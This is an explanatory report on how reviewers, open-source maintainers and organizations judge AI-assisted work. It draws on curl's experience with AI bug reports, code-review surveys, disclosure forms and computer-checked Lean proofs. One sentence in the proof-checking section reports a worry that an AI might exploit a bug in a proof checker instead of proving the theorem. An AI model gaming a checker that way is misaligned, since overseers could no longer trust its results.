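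A mandatory section on AI use makes it harder for authors to say nothing, but they can still understate what the AI did. All 160 papers that Leysen's team first drew from the 2027 submissions had the section, and no authors claimed to have worked without AI. In 61 papers, the authors reported only help with writing and similar tasks, and in 24 they reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. Some statements were too vague to classify with confidence. For example, "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting commas or producing most of the argument. If reviewers penalize the use of agents but not writing help, as some of the AI reviewers did, authors have a reason to choose the vaguer phrase.

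Disclosure rules can also reveal more than authors want. ICLR requires authors to disclose help with translation, so reviewers can infer that an author may not be a native English speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend hiding disclosures of language help during review for this reason. Authors who avoid AI may also worry about how reviewers will see them. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, a commentary on journal policies, points out that reviewers who struggle with awkward English might wonder why the author didn't use a language model to fix it.

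### What hiding does to the remaining labels

The earlier example of missing labels assumed that people who leave them off are no more careless than anyone else. In practice, who hides AI use can matter more than how many people do. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 papers involve little AI and 10% of them are seriously defective. AI agents ran the experiments for the other 400. Half of those authors checked everything, and 10% of their papers are defective. The other half checked very little, and 40% of theirs are. (These numbers are invented.)

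| Who discloses the agent | Labelled papers that are defective | Unlabelled papers that are defective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 25% | 10% |
| Half of each group | 25% | 14% |
| Only authors who checked | 10% | 17.5% |
| Only authors who did not check | 40% | 10% |

If careless authors are also less honest, as in the third row, labelled papers are safer than unlabelled ones, and a reviewer who marks them down penalizes the better group. If careful authors are the ones who hide an agent's help, because they run little risk of exposure and feel the penalty is unfair to them, the labelled papers are the most dangerous. The label is then more informative, but only half of the papers that agents helped produce carry it.

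A reviewer who sees only the labels cannot tell which of these situations applies. The penalty may also reinforce itself. When careful authors stop disclosing AI use, the remaining labelled papers look worse, which gives reviewers more reason to penalize the label and the next most careful authors more reason to drop it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes a related argument that voluntary disclosure will not become a workable standard, based on George Akerlof's 1970 work on markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do.

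One way to counter this is to pay for honesty. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 people to write image captions, then offered them $1 if their answer about whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT matched the prediction of AI-detection software. This rewards people for guessing the detector's result, which is the same as rewarding honesty only if the detector is accurate. They also found that people used outside tools about twice as often when they knew ChatGPT, rather than a person, would grade their captions (about 20% compared with 10%, judging mainly by how often they pasted in text). If authors react similarly, they will have more AI use to disclose as AI reviewers become more common.

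Reviewers face the same choice about whether to disclose their own use of AI. Many journals forbid them to use it, so a reviewer who has used it can't say so without admitting to breaking the rules. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited use, but reviewers who use a language model must disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves, so the conference can see what the AI changed.

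## Open-source maintainers facing AI-written reports and code

The maintainers of an open-source project decide what goes into software that anyone may use and copy. Unlike conference reviewers, who get a limited number of papers and a deadline, maintainers can get a bug report or a pull request from a stranger at any time. Most projects have only one maintainer, and many run on people's spare time, according to slides from a 2026 talk by Daniel Stenberg. Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars and games consoles contain it, and he estimates that it has thirty billion installations.

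Maintainers have a better practical reason than most reviewers to reject work because of its origin. Someone can ask a chatbot to find a security flaw and send its answer to the project with almost no effort, but checking that answer can take several people hours. Maintainers can't safely skip the check, because a real flaw could endanger everyone who uses the software. Their response may also affect how many more reports arrive, since a project that patiently investigates every machine-written claim gives people a reason to keep sending them. The policy editor, by contrast, gets the same number of briefings however she treats them.

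In July 2025, curl was getting about two security reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Only about 5% of all the reports had turned out to describe real flaws that an attacker could exploit. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

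### When it is cheapest to stop reading

Suppose that checking a report takes four person-hours in all. (Stenberg's figures allow anything from one and a half to twelve.) If the team checks everything, then

hours spent per genuine vulnerability = 4 ÷ share of reports that are valid

Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of curl's vulnerability reports were valid in earlier years, but fewer than 5% have been since 2025. If each report takes four hours to review, a fall from 15% to 5% raises the time needed to find one vulnerability from about 27 hours to 80.

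Suppose the team values learning of a typical vulnerability at 60 hours of its time, an invented figure. Checking every report is then worthwhile only if more than 4 ÷ 60, or 6.7%, of them are valid. That threshold lies between curl's old rate and its new one, so if the only alternative is to read nothing, reading nothing would now be the better policy.

Maintainers can also screen reports quickly first. Suppose one person spends six minutes on each report, checking whether it includes a working demonstration of the flaw, and that 90% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones pass. The team then fully checks only the reports that pass.

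| Share of reports that are valid | Hours per vulnerability, checking everything | Hours per vulnerability, with a quick look first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 27 | 10 |
| 5% | 80 | 23 |
| 1% | 400 | 103 |

The quick look misses one vulnerability in ten, but with it, reading reports is worthwhile as long as at least about 1.8% of them are valid. Below that share, it is better to reject them all unread. Curl already filters pull requests in a similar way, by running about 200 automated checks on each one before a person needs to spend time on it. Stenberg thinks these checks are why AI-written pull requests had not been a problem for curl by January 2026, although they had been for other projects.

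Rejecting obvious AI work would have helped curl less than the complaints about slop suggest. If the team had thrown out the 20% of reports that were slop, 6.25% of the remaining reports would have been valid, up from 5% of all reports, and the team would have spent 64 hours per vulnerability instead of 80. Nearly four in five of the invalid reports were not recognizable slop. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but maintainers can't reject a report on those grounds when they can't tell that AI was involved.

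The calculation also treats all vulnerabilities as equally valuable. If one report in 500 reveals a flaw so serious that the team would give 5,000 hours to know about it, the chance of finding it justifies spending up to ten hours on each report, and checking one takes only four. A team that rejects reports unread never learns which one described the serious flaw. Most of the harm from missing it would fall on users, so the policy that saves maintainers the most time may be bad for everyone else.

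### What a blanket rejection would have missed

Calling a report slop judges its quality as well as its origin. Unlike a correctly applied rule against slop, a rule against AI help also rejects good reports. The difference between the two rules mattered little to curl in May 2025, when Stenberg wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that the project had not seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

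Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of December 13, 2025 that AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities curl was about to announce. Two of that week's six reports were still clearly slop. AISLE, a company that sells an AI tool for finding flaws, counts 24 curl pull requests and five officially catalogued vulnerabilities from its tool before curl stopped paying for reports. By January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to an interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban based on the evidence from May 2025 would therefore have been out of date by the end of the year.

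The most serious loss would have been a report that Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic made on September 15, 2026, about a flaw she found with the company's new scanning service for open-source code. A malicious server could interrupt an upload from curl in a way that made curl use memory it had already released, and might then run the attacker's code on the victim's machine. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would have been difficult and a crash more likely. Even so, the team rated the flaw "high", a rating it had given to only two others since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

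AI tools also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the eight to ten months before May 2026. A ban on AI-assisted reports would not have prevented all of these fixes, because the maintainers ran some of the tools themselves. People might have found some of the flaws without AI, though an attacker might have found them first.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

Until the end of January 2026, curl had a *bug bounty*, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 of them since 2019. Stenberg ended the bounty to remove the incentive to report invented vulnerabilities. The change applied to every reporter, whatever tools they used.

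Reports fell sharply in February, then rose again from March, when most were much better.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Signs of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Fewer than in 2025 | More than 15% | Not given |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | About 20% were slop |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Nearly all |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | All |

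The spring confirmation rate, which comes from daily.dev's summary *High-Quality Chaos*, was back at its level from the years before AI slop, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI. Those signs no longer helped identify worthless reports.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. The tools were also getting better, and curl twice changed the site where it accepted reports in those months. Stenberg suspected the money had been a large part of the problem, but other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase in reports.

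By autumn, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Rejecting AI-assisted reports would now mean rejecting them all, and labeling them as AI-assisted wouldn't help anyone decide which to read first. He no longer calls such reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though far too long. He complains that many people still think curl's problem is made-up reports.

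The problem is now the number of reports worth reading. In May 2026 curl was getting more than one a day. At four person-hours each, that is at least 28 person-hours a week, up from eight in mid-2025. The team accepted no reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts, so that its members could rest. According to Stenberg's August email, the team feared being overwhelmed with reports when it reopened, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability.

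Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only reports of more serious flaws stay private. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below that level. Stenberg accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier, but he saw no other way to share the work.

The team has also raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Anthropic's service reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, of which the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. So 11% of the reports described a vulnerability, and 91% described a real problem. A project that judged the service only by the first figure would badly underrate it.

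Stenberg writes in his guide for reporters that how someone found a flaw rarely matters to maintainers. He asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words, a script that demonstrates the flaw and, if possible, a fix. This moves work from the maintainers back to the reporter.

### How reviewers say they treat AI-generated code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries to find out whether reviewers treat AI work differently. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-generated pull requests. Each person answered similar questions about pull requests written by people and ones written mainly by AI.

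Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-generated code less than human-written code, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-generated code more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-generated code. The researchers also asked what respondents would do if part of a change was probably correct but they couldn't verify it in time.

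| Reported habit | Human-written | AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change until someone settles the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve the change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
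| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These habits are self-reported, and the survey did not measure whether the reviewers' decisions were accurate. Many of these reviewers say they have a higher threshold for AI-generated code, but that doesn't mean they are better at telling good code from bad. They also may not act as they report, since experiments with labelled code have mostly found little or no detectable change in what reviewers accept.

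Blocking more changes will delay sound ones as well as defective ones. But the delay may be short, because these reviewers said they would block the change only until someone resolved the doubt.

Some of the reported differences could still improve sensitivity. More people said they would run or inspect the tests for AI-generated code (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), and more said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it (20.5%, compared with 11.1%). But they did not report using more checking methods overall. They relied less on asking the author for clarification and gave writing feedback a lower priority.

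The distinction between using tests and trusting them makes sense, because AI can write a test that passes only because it repeats the code's mistake. A reviewer might reasonably run an AI-written test to learn something without treating a pass as grounds to approve the change. The survey can't show how often AI-written tests repeat the code's mistakes.

### Who bears the cost

A companion paper from the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, looks at how reviewers ration their time. More than three-quarters (77.8%) said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-generated ones became common in their projects. About a quarter (25.9%) called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about uneven effort, 43% described strain or frustration at doing work the contributor had skipped. One complained of spending an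 hour on review because a contributor wanted to save ten minutes.

Newcomers may be worse off too. Reviewers often use comments to teach new contributors how the project works, and some said they had stopped writing long explanations for code that looked like unedited AI output. If they wrongly assume AI wrote the code, a beginner who wrote every line gets a shorter explanation. The paper also cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. That could be because the contributions got worse or because projects became more defensive.

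Only 12.6% of respondents said they would close a pull request from a newcomer they suspected of low effort because it looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Common reasons for putting off a review were problems a maintainer can notice in a few minutes: a vague, generic AI-written description (64.9%), a very large change that the contributor had not split up (51.0%) and missing tests (51.0%).

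How much respondents discounted AI work depended on the kind of change. The researchers asked them how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For code reorganized with no intended change in what it did, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's work and 19.7% an AI's. The gap was smaller for security-sensitive code, at 8.4% and 5.4%, because few respondents would accept it unexplained from either source. The researchers always asked about human code first, and their AI question referred to "human explanation", so they treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of origin alone.

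### Bans, disclosure and taking responsibility

Few prominent projects seem to ban AI help entirely. According to the companion paper, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required human involvement. So at most 26 of the 1,000 projects could have had a complete ban.

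A ban on AI-assisted work is quick to apply when the origin is obvious, but it rejects good work and gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. In May 2025, curl adopted a narrower rule and began banning anyone who sent a report the team considered slop. Two months later, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no slowdown and noted that a banned person could open a new account. Some senders also seemed to believe they were helping, and the threat of a ban is unlikely to deter them.

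At the same time, curl began requiring every reporter to say whether they had used AI. Stenberg warned that anyone who said yes could expect many follow-up questions to prove that they understood the report. The questions were reasonable, but they penalized disclosure, and reporters could avoid them by saying no. The slop continued after this rule too, though two months is a short trial and nobody knows how many reports there would have been without it.

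Slightly better evidence comes from other projects. Chen and colleagues found that projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, along with differences in code quality. The policies may not have caused these differences, since projects that write them may already be better organized. Disclosure at least gives some reviewers information they say they want. When the survey asked what would make review more efficient, 35.6% chose a summary of which parts of an AI-generated change came from AI and which parts a person had edited.

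The third kind of rule allows AI help as long as a person understands the work and answers for it. Curl now comes closest to this. Its maintainers take responsibility for every line they accept, however its author produced it, and Stenberg's guide asks people who report flaws to explain them in their own words and stay available for questions. This addresses much of TsviBT's objection that readers of AI text have nobody to question about it. It also lets careful people who use AI contribute.

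The survey suggests that respondents care more about whether a contributor understands an AI-generated change than about whether someone is named to maintain it. Only 12.6% listed naming a person to maintain the change among the most useful things a contributor could provide, about the same share as for human-written code. But 33.9% chose a statement that the contributor could explain and maintain the change, twice the share for human-written code.

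However, anyone can paste in that statement, and an AI can write it. It becomes more convincing when the contributor has to answer questions about the change, and 82.4% of respondents gave a lot of weight to how newcomers responded to initial feedback. Asking questions takes reviewers' time, so a project with many unfamiliar contributors and few maintainers may be able to do it only for contributions that have passed a quicker check. Neither paper reports a test of whether reviewers catch more faults under an accountability rule than under a ban or a disclosure rule.

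## How organizations can set scrutiny by evidence and risk

A maintainer might reject bug reports that look AI-written, or reject those that include no working demonstration of the flaw. Once nearly every report to curl involved AI, only the requirement for a demonstration was still useful.

Organizations have several ways to base scrutiny on evidence about the work and on the harm a mistake would do, but there is little evidence that these measures help. Researchers have tested something close to two of them, delaying what a reviewer sees and asking authors for fuller disclosure. Neither experiment counted the faults reviewers found in AI-assisted work. The case for setting review by harm, tracking error rates and planting faults rests mostly on arithmetic.

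### Judging the work before seeing the label

An organization can keep an AI label from lowering a reviewer's mark by hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded the mark. For example, a policy editor would read a briefing on flood insurance, record her mark and list the errors she found before learning that AI had helped. She could still change the mark if she gave a reason, such as an error she found on a second look. Her manager could then tell whether she lowered the mark because of new evidence about the briefing or only because of the label.

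The closest experiment hid AI advice rather than an AI label. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes how Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to stop 199 people from simply accepting an AI's answer, such as making them answer first. These interruptions reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it. Explanations of the AI's answers had not reduced it. The most effective interruptions were the least popular, and the benefits went mainly to people who tend to think hard anyway. An organization that judged these interruptions by reviewers' satisfaction would probably drop them.

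This is only indirect support, because hiding an answer protects against trusting AI too much, whereas hiding a label protects against the opposite error. None of the label experiments on stories, X-rays and code tested this measure, because people saw the label before they gave their ratings.

It can also fail in practice. Colleagues often know who uses AI, and some coding tools list themselves as co-authors. Reviewers may try to guess the origin and pay less attention to the content, as some of Akpinar's readers seemed to. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless when a system requires a reason.

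A more serious objection is that hiding the label discards information. Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, argues that people and AI fail in different ways, so a reviewer who knows the origin of the work can look for the mistakes typical of it. In an invented example, an editor has 100 AI-assisted briefings and 100 others. One in ten of the AI-assisted briefings contains a made-up reference, compared with one in 200 of the others, and checking a briefing's references takes 20 minutes. If she can see the labels, she can check only the AI-assisted briefings and find ten with made-up references in about 33 hours. If she can't, she must either take about 67 hours to check everything and find those ten and perhaps one more, or skip the check and pass them all. Tang's experiment gives this objection some support, since people who knew that Copilot had written parts of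 the code fixed more of its faults.

Hiding labels may also lead reviewers to trust work too much. In the experiment with labelled pictures, people seem to have been reassured when a label was missing, and a reviewer who never sees a label may assume that a person wrote and checked everything. An organization that hides labels should at least tell reviewers that any item might be AI-assisted.

Revealing the AI label after the first verdict keeps most of the information but requires a second look. Whether to hide the label at all depends on what the review is for. In a contest or at a conference, a small discount can decide who gets in, so the case for hiding the label at first is strong. In a safety check of medical software, missing an unfamiliar kind of error could hurt somebody, so it is probably better to show the label from the start and accept some unfair marks.

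### Saying what AI did and what a person checked

"Prepared with AI assistance" gives the editor little to act on. She would know to start with the references if she read instead, "AI drafted sections 2 and 3 from the author's notes. The author checked every figure against the insurers' tables, but nobody checked the references."

Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026) includes a label of this kind from KXAN, an American television station. KXAN told readers that journalists had gathered all the facts, that AI had helped convert the article into its current format, and that staff had edited and approved the result. Such detail might also protect authors. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, an AI label did no detectable harm once readers learned that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft.

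Authors rarely give this much detail unprompted. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, had 31 academics write a disclosure statement for one of their own papers, first unaided and then with a form called DAISY. The form has a question about AI's part in each of six activities, such as coding, analysis and drafting, and generates a statement from the answers. On average, the unaided statements contained 1.90 of the six items the researchers looked for, and the generated ones 4.42.

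| Item in the statement | Written unaided | Generated by the form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% |
| What it was for | 77% | 84% |
| How much AI did | 13% | 74% |
| That the authors take responsibility | 16% | 81% |

One statement written without the form mentioned only help with grammar. The version written with the form also listed help with drafting or rewriting some of the text and producing or revising several figures or tables.

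The comparison probably overstates the form's benefit, because everyone used it second, after thinking about the question once, and it has fields for the same items that the researchers counted. For a reviewer, a bigger weakness is that none of the six items covers what a person checked. The form does have a field for human review steps, but the researchers did not score what authors wrote there. They also studied authors, so their results can't show whether reviewers find more errors when they have a fuller statement. A better form will also achieve little where journals don't insist on it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues looked at 100 recent papers and found AI statements in two, one of which said that the authors had used no AI.

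Spinellis proposes that programmers attach a standard record to each software change, listing the AI tool, model, prompts and the AI's role, such as generating code or fixing a bug. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, the company can then find other changes made with that model. The format has no line for what a person checked, but teams can add one, such as "Author ran the upload tests but did not review the error handling."

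Even a detailed disclosure statement is only a claim. Some academics who helped to design DAISY described disclosure as an honour system, and anyone can write that they verified everything, just as open-source contributors can paste in a promise to answer for their code. Jarmak recommends questions that call for specific evidence, such as which access restriction a change affected and which refused request shows that the restriction still works. The editor could ask which totals the author recomputed and from what source. Employers can also make honesty less risky by openly encouraging AI use, which reduced the loss of trust in the time-report game.

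### Setting the depth of review by the harm a mistake would do

Suppose a software company has 1,000 changes to review, and 60 contain a serious defect (all numbers here are invented). Half of the changes are AI-assisted, and they contain 35 of the 60 defects. The company also classes 300 changes as high-risk because they affect things like payments, passwords or stored data, and these contain 45 of the 60 defects. A deep review catches 80% of defects and a light review catches 30%, but the company can't review every change deeply.

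If reviewers do deep reviews of every change labelled AI, they catch 28 of the 35 defects in those changes and 7.5 of the other 25, or 35.5 in total. If they do deep reviews of the high-risk changes instead, they catch 36 of the 45 defects in those changes and 4.5 of the other 15, or 40.5 in total. They therefore catch five more defects with 200 fewer deep reviews when they choose by risk.

The result would be different if AI-assisted work were much worse. If the AI-assisted half held 55 of the 60 defects, going deep on that half would catch 45.5. More generally,

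defects caught = 18 + 0.5 × defects in the changes that get a deep review

because light review of everything would catch 18 of the 60, and deep review catches another half of the defects in whichever changes it covers. Reviewing by label therefore catches more than reviewing by risk only if the AI-assisted half holds more than 45 of the defects.

Even then, the advantage depends on the extra work. If reviewers had time for only 300 deep reviews and picked 300 AI-assisted changes at random, they would cover about 33 of the 55 defects and catch 34.5 in all, still fewer than 40.5.

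The company can also use both kinds of information. The table shows one way to divide the original 60 defects that is consistent with the totals.

| | AI-assisted | No AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk | 27 in 150 (18%) | 18 in 150 (12%) |
| Other | 8 in 350 (2.3%) | 7 in 350 (2.0%) |

With these figures, a high-risk change made without AI is about five times as likely to be defective as a lower-risk AI-assisted change, so it should get a deep review first. Knowing whether AI was used helps mainly in choosing among high-risk changes. If the company had time for only 150 deep reviews, it should use them on the AI-assisted high-risk changes.

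The total number of missed defects also understates the harm of setting scrutiny by the AI label. Reviewers who did so would miss 18 of the 45 high-risk defects, which do the most damage, while reviewers who set scrutiny by risk would miss nine.

This assumes that the company can recognize a high-risk change. If the 300 changes it picked held only 35 of the defects, reviewers would catch 35.5, no more than if they had followed the label. People may judge risk by whatever is easiest to see, such as size, but Jarmak points out that a large change is not necessarily risky. Complexity may be a better guide, since reviewers in Singh's experiment passed more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Authors in a hurry may also describe their changes as routine to avoid a deep review.

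A deep review also needs enough time. Jarmak cites a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from over-relying on AI more severe, but not more frequent. If the same is true of code review, a company that requires deep reviews without extending its deadlines may lose much of the benefit on the changes that matter most.

None of the teams that tested labels on code compared reviewing by label with reviewing by risk. The example's result depends on the numbers it uses, so a company would have to measure its own.

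### Tracking error rates by task and source

To get those numbers, a company could record the kind of task each change involved, whether AI helped (and which model), how deep the review was, and any defects found during review or after release.

Raw counts from such records can be misleading. Suppose the company already gives a deep review to everything labelled AI. Its reviewers find 28 defects in the AI-assisted half of its changes and 7.5 in the other half, so AI-assisted changes look nearly four times as bad. The two halves actually contain 35 and 25 defects, a ratio of 1.4. A manager who looked only at the review records would think they justified the policy.

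Counting failures after release leads to the opposite mistake. Reviewers missed seven defects in the AI-assisted half and 17.5 in the other, so the changes made without AI look two and a half times as bad. The company has to add the two counts, which works only if the missed defects eventually surface. A quicker method is to give a random sample of both kinds of change the same deep review. Jarmak similarly recommends checking a sample of work that raised no alarm, to estimate how much reviewers miss.

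Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. The defect rates in the example are 7% for AI-assisted changes and 5% for the rest. Even if the company found every defect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. The company would need about 2,200 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. But the difference between high-risk changes (15%) and the others (2.1%) would be obvious from the first 1,000 changes. A company will therefore usually learn which tasks are most prone to defects long before it learns whether using AI makes defects more likely.

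By the time a company has enough data, the AI may have changed. The share of curl's reports that were valid roughly tripled in about a year. Recording the model's version, as Spinellis suggests, lets the company discard figures for tools that nobody uses any more, but it also leaves fewer changes in each group. And if managers use the figures against individual workers, they will stop admitting they used AI, and the records will become useless.

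With reliable error rates, reviewers would at least know how well a label predicts errors. None of the label experiments tested whether people who know the true rates make better decisions.

### Planting faults to measure reviewers

In the example, the company knows that deep review catches 80% of defects. A real company can count the defects its reviewers catch, but not the ones that everyone misses. It can estimate the catch rate by planting faults, because it knows how many it planted.

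A company could mix faulty changes and comparable sound ones into its reviewers' ordinary work to measure each review method's sensitivity as well as its strictness. Putting AI labels on a random half of these test items would also show whether the labels help. Singh's experiment used a similar design, but a company could repeat it with its own code and reviewers.

These tests give only a rough measure of an individual reviewer's performance. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, her true rate could plausibly be anything from 48% to 85%. A team's pooled results are much more precise, so the method is better suited to comparing ways of reviewing than to appraising individual performance. Relying on naturally occurring defects would be even less precise. Jarmak describes a sample of 100 items with only two defects, where missing one changes the catch rate by 50 percentage points.

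The results also depend on which faults the company plants. Reviewers who are good at spotting typical human slips may miss typical AI mistakes, so the planted faults should include real errors from the tools people use now. Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted items, and someone has to keep the faults they miss from reaching customers. Every test item also takes time away from real work, which would be hard to justify for volunteers such as curl's security team.

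None of the label experiments planted faults in an organization's everyday work for long enough to see whether reviewers got better at catching them or just got used to them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, review can now be so thorough that reviewers don't need to trust the source. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, people who work with Lean had certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established.

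1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, when nobody had a proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it successfully, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without an error.
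3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step follows from earlier ones. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge or the AI, and a proof's origin hardly matters once it has passed checks like these. Sutherland ran his checks with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, but anyone who distrusted it could rerun them on a powerful enough computer.

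But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what was meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. The actual theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero gives a counterexample to the two-line version.

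People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone wrote a version of Fermat's theorem that covered only exponents divisible by four, Fermat's own argument would prove it. The computer would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified the whole theorem.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The blog post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.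 OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so and put too much trust in the label "checked in Lean".

The checking software can also be wrong. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do this without being told to. In response, Breitner wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

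A successful check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities look to mathematicians to explain the new ideas in the proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) discuss the push to formalize all known mathematics as quickly as possible. They support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

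Checking proofs this way used to be extremely laborious. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers. So AI has made it easier to produce doubtful proofs, but also much easier to check them.

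Most work has no formal statement to prove, and no computer can certify that a briefing gives good advice on flood insurance. But a spreadsheet can recompute its totals and a script can confirm that its references exist, whoever wrote the briefing. The editor could then spend her time on whether the argument makes sense. Making checks easier may also lead people to do more of them. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with a task, instead of accepting the AI's answer, when checking was easier or more was at stake.

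### A limit on volume whatever the origin

None of these measures helps much if reviewers have more work than they can look at. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv, a site where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review, has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while the site improves its tools and procedures. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support requests that month, more than one for every five papers.

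The cap applies equally to human and AI-assisted papers, so it gives authors no reason to hide their use of AI, and moderators don't have to guess who used it. Rejected papers count towards the cap, which should encourage people to submit only their best work.

The rule is also crude because it ignores both quality and origin. It lets a careless researcher post two bad papers but makes a careful one with three good papers hold one back. Avasthi (2026), who used Claude to organize her objections and said so at the top of her post, complains that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science gets published each month. She argues that AI tools let people do real research faster, so high output no longer means something is wrong.

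The limit is easy to get around as well. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could post ten joint papers a month. If most of the growth comes from people who post one or two papers each, a limit of two will hardly affect it.

Moderators could allow more papers from people whose earlier submissions caused no trouble. They wouldn't have to ask who or what wrote the papers, but newcomers would face the strictest limit.
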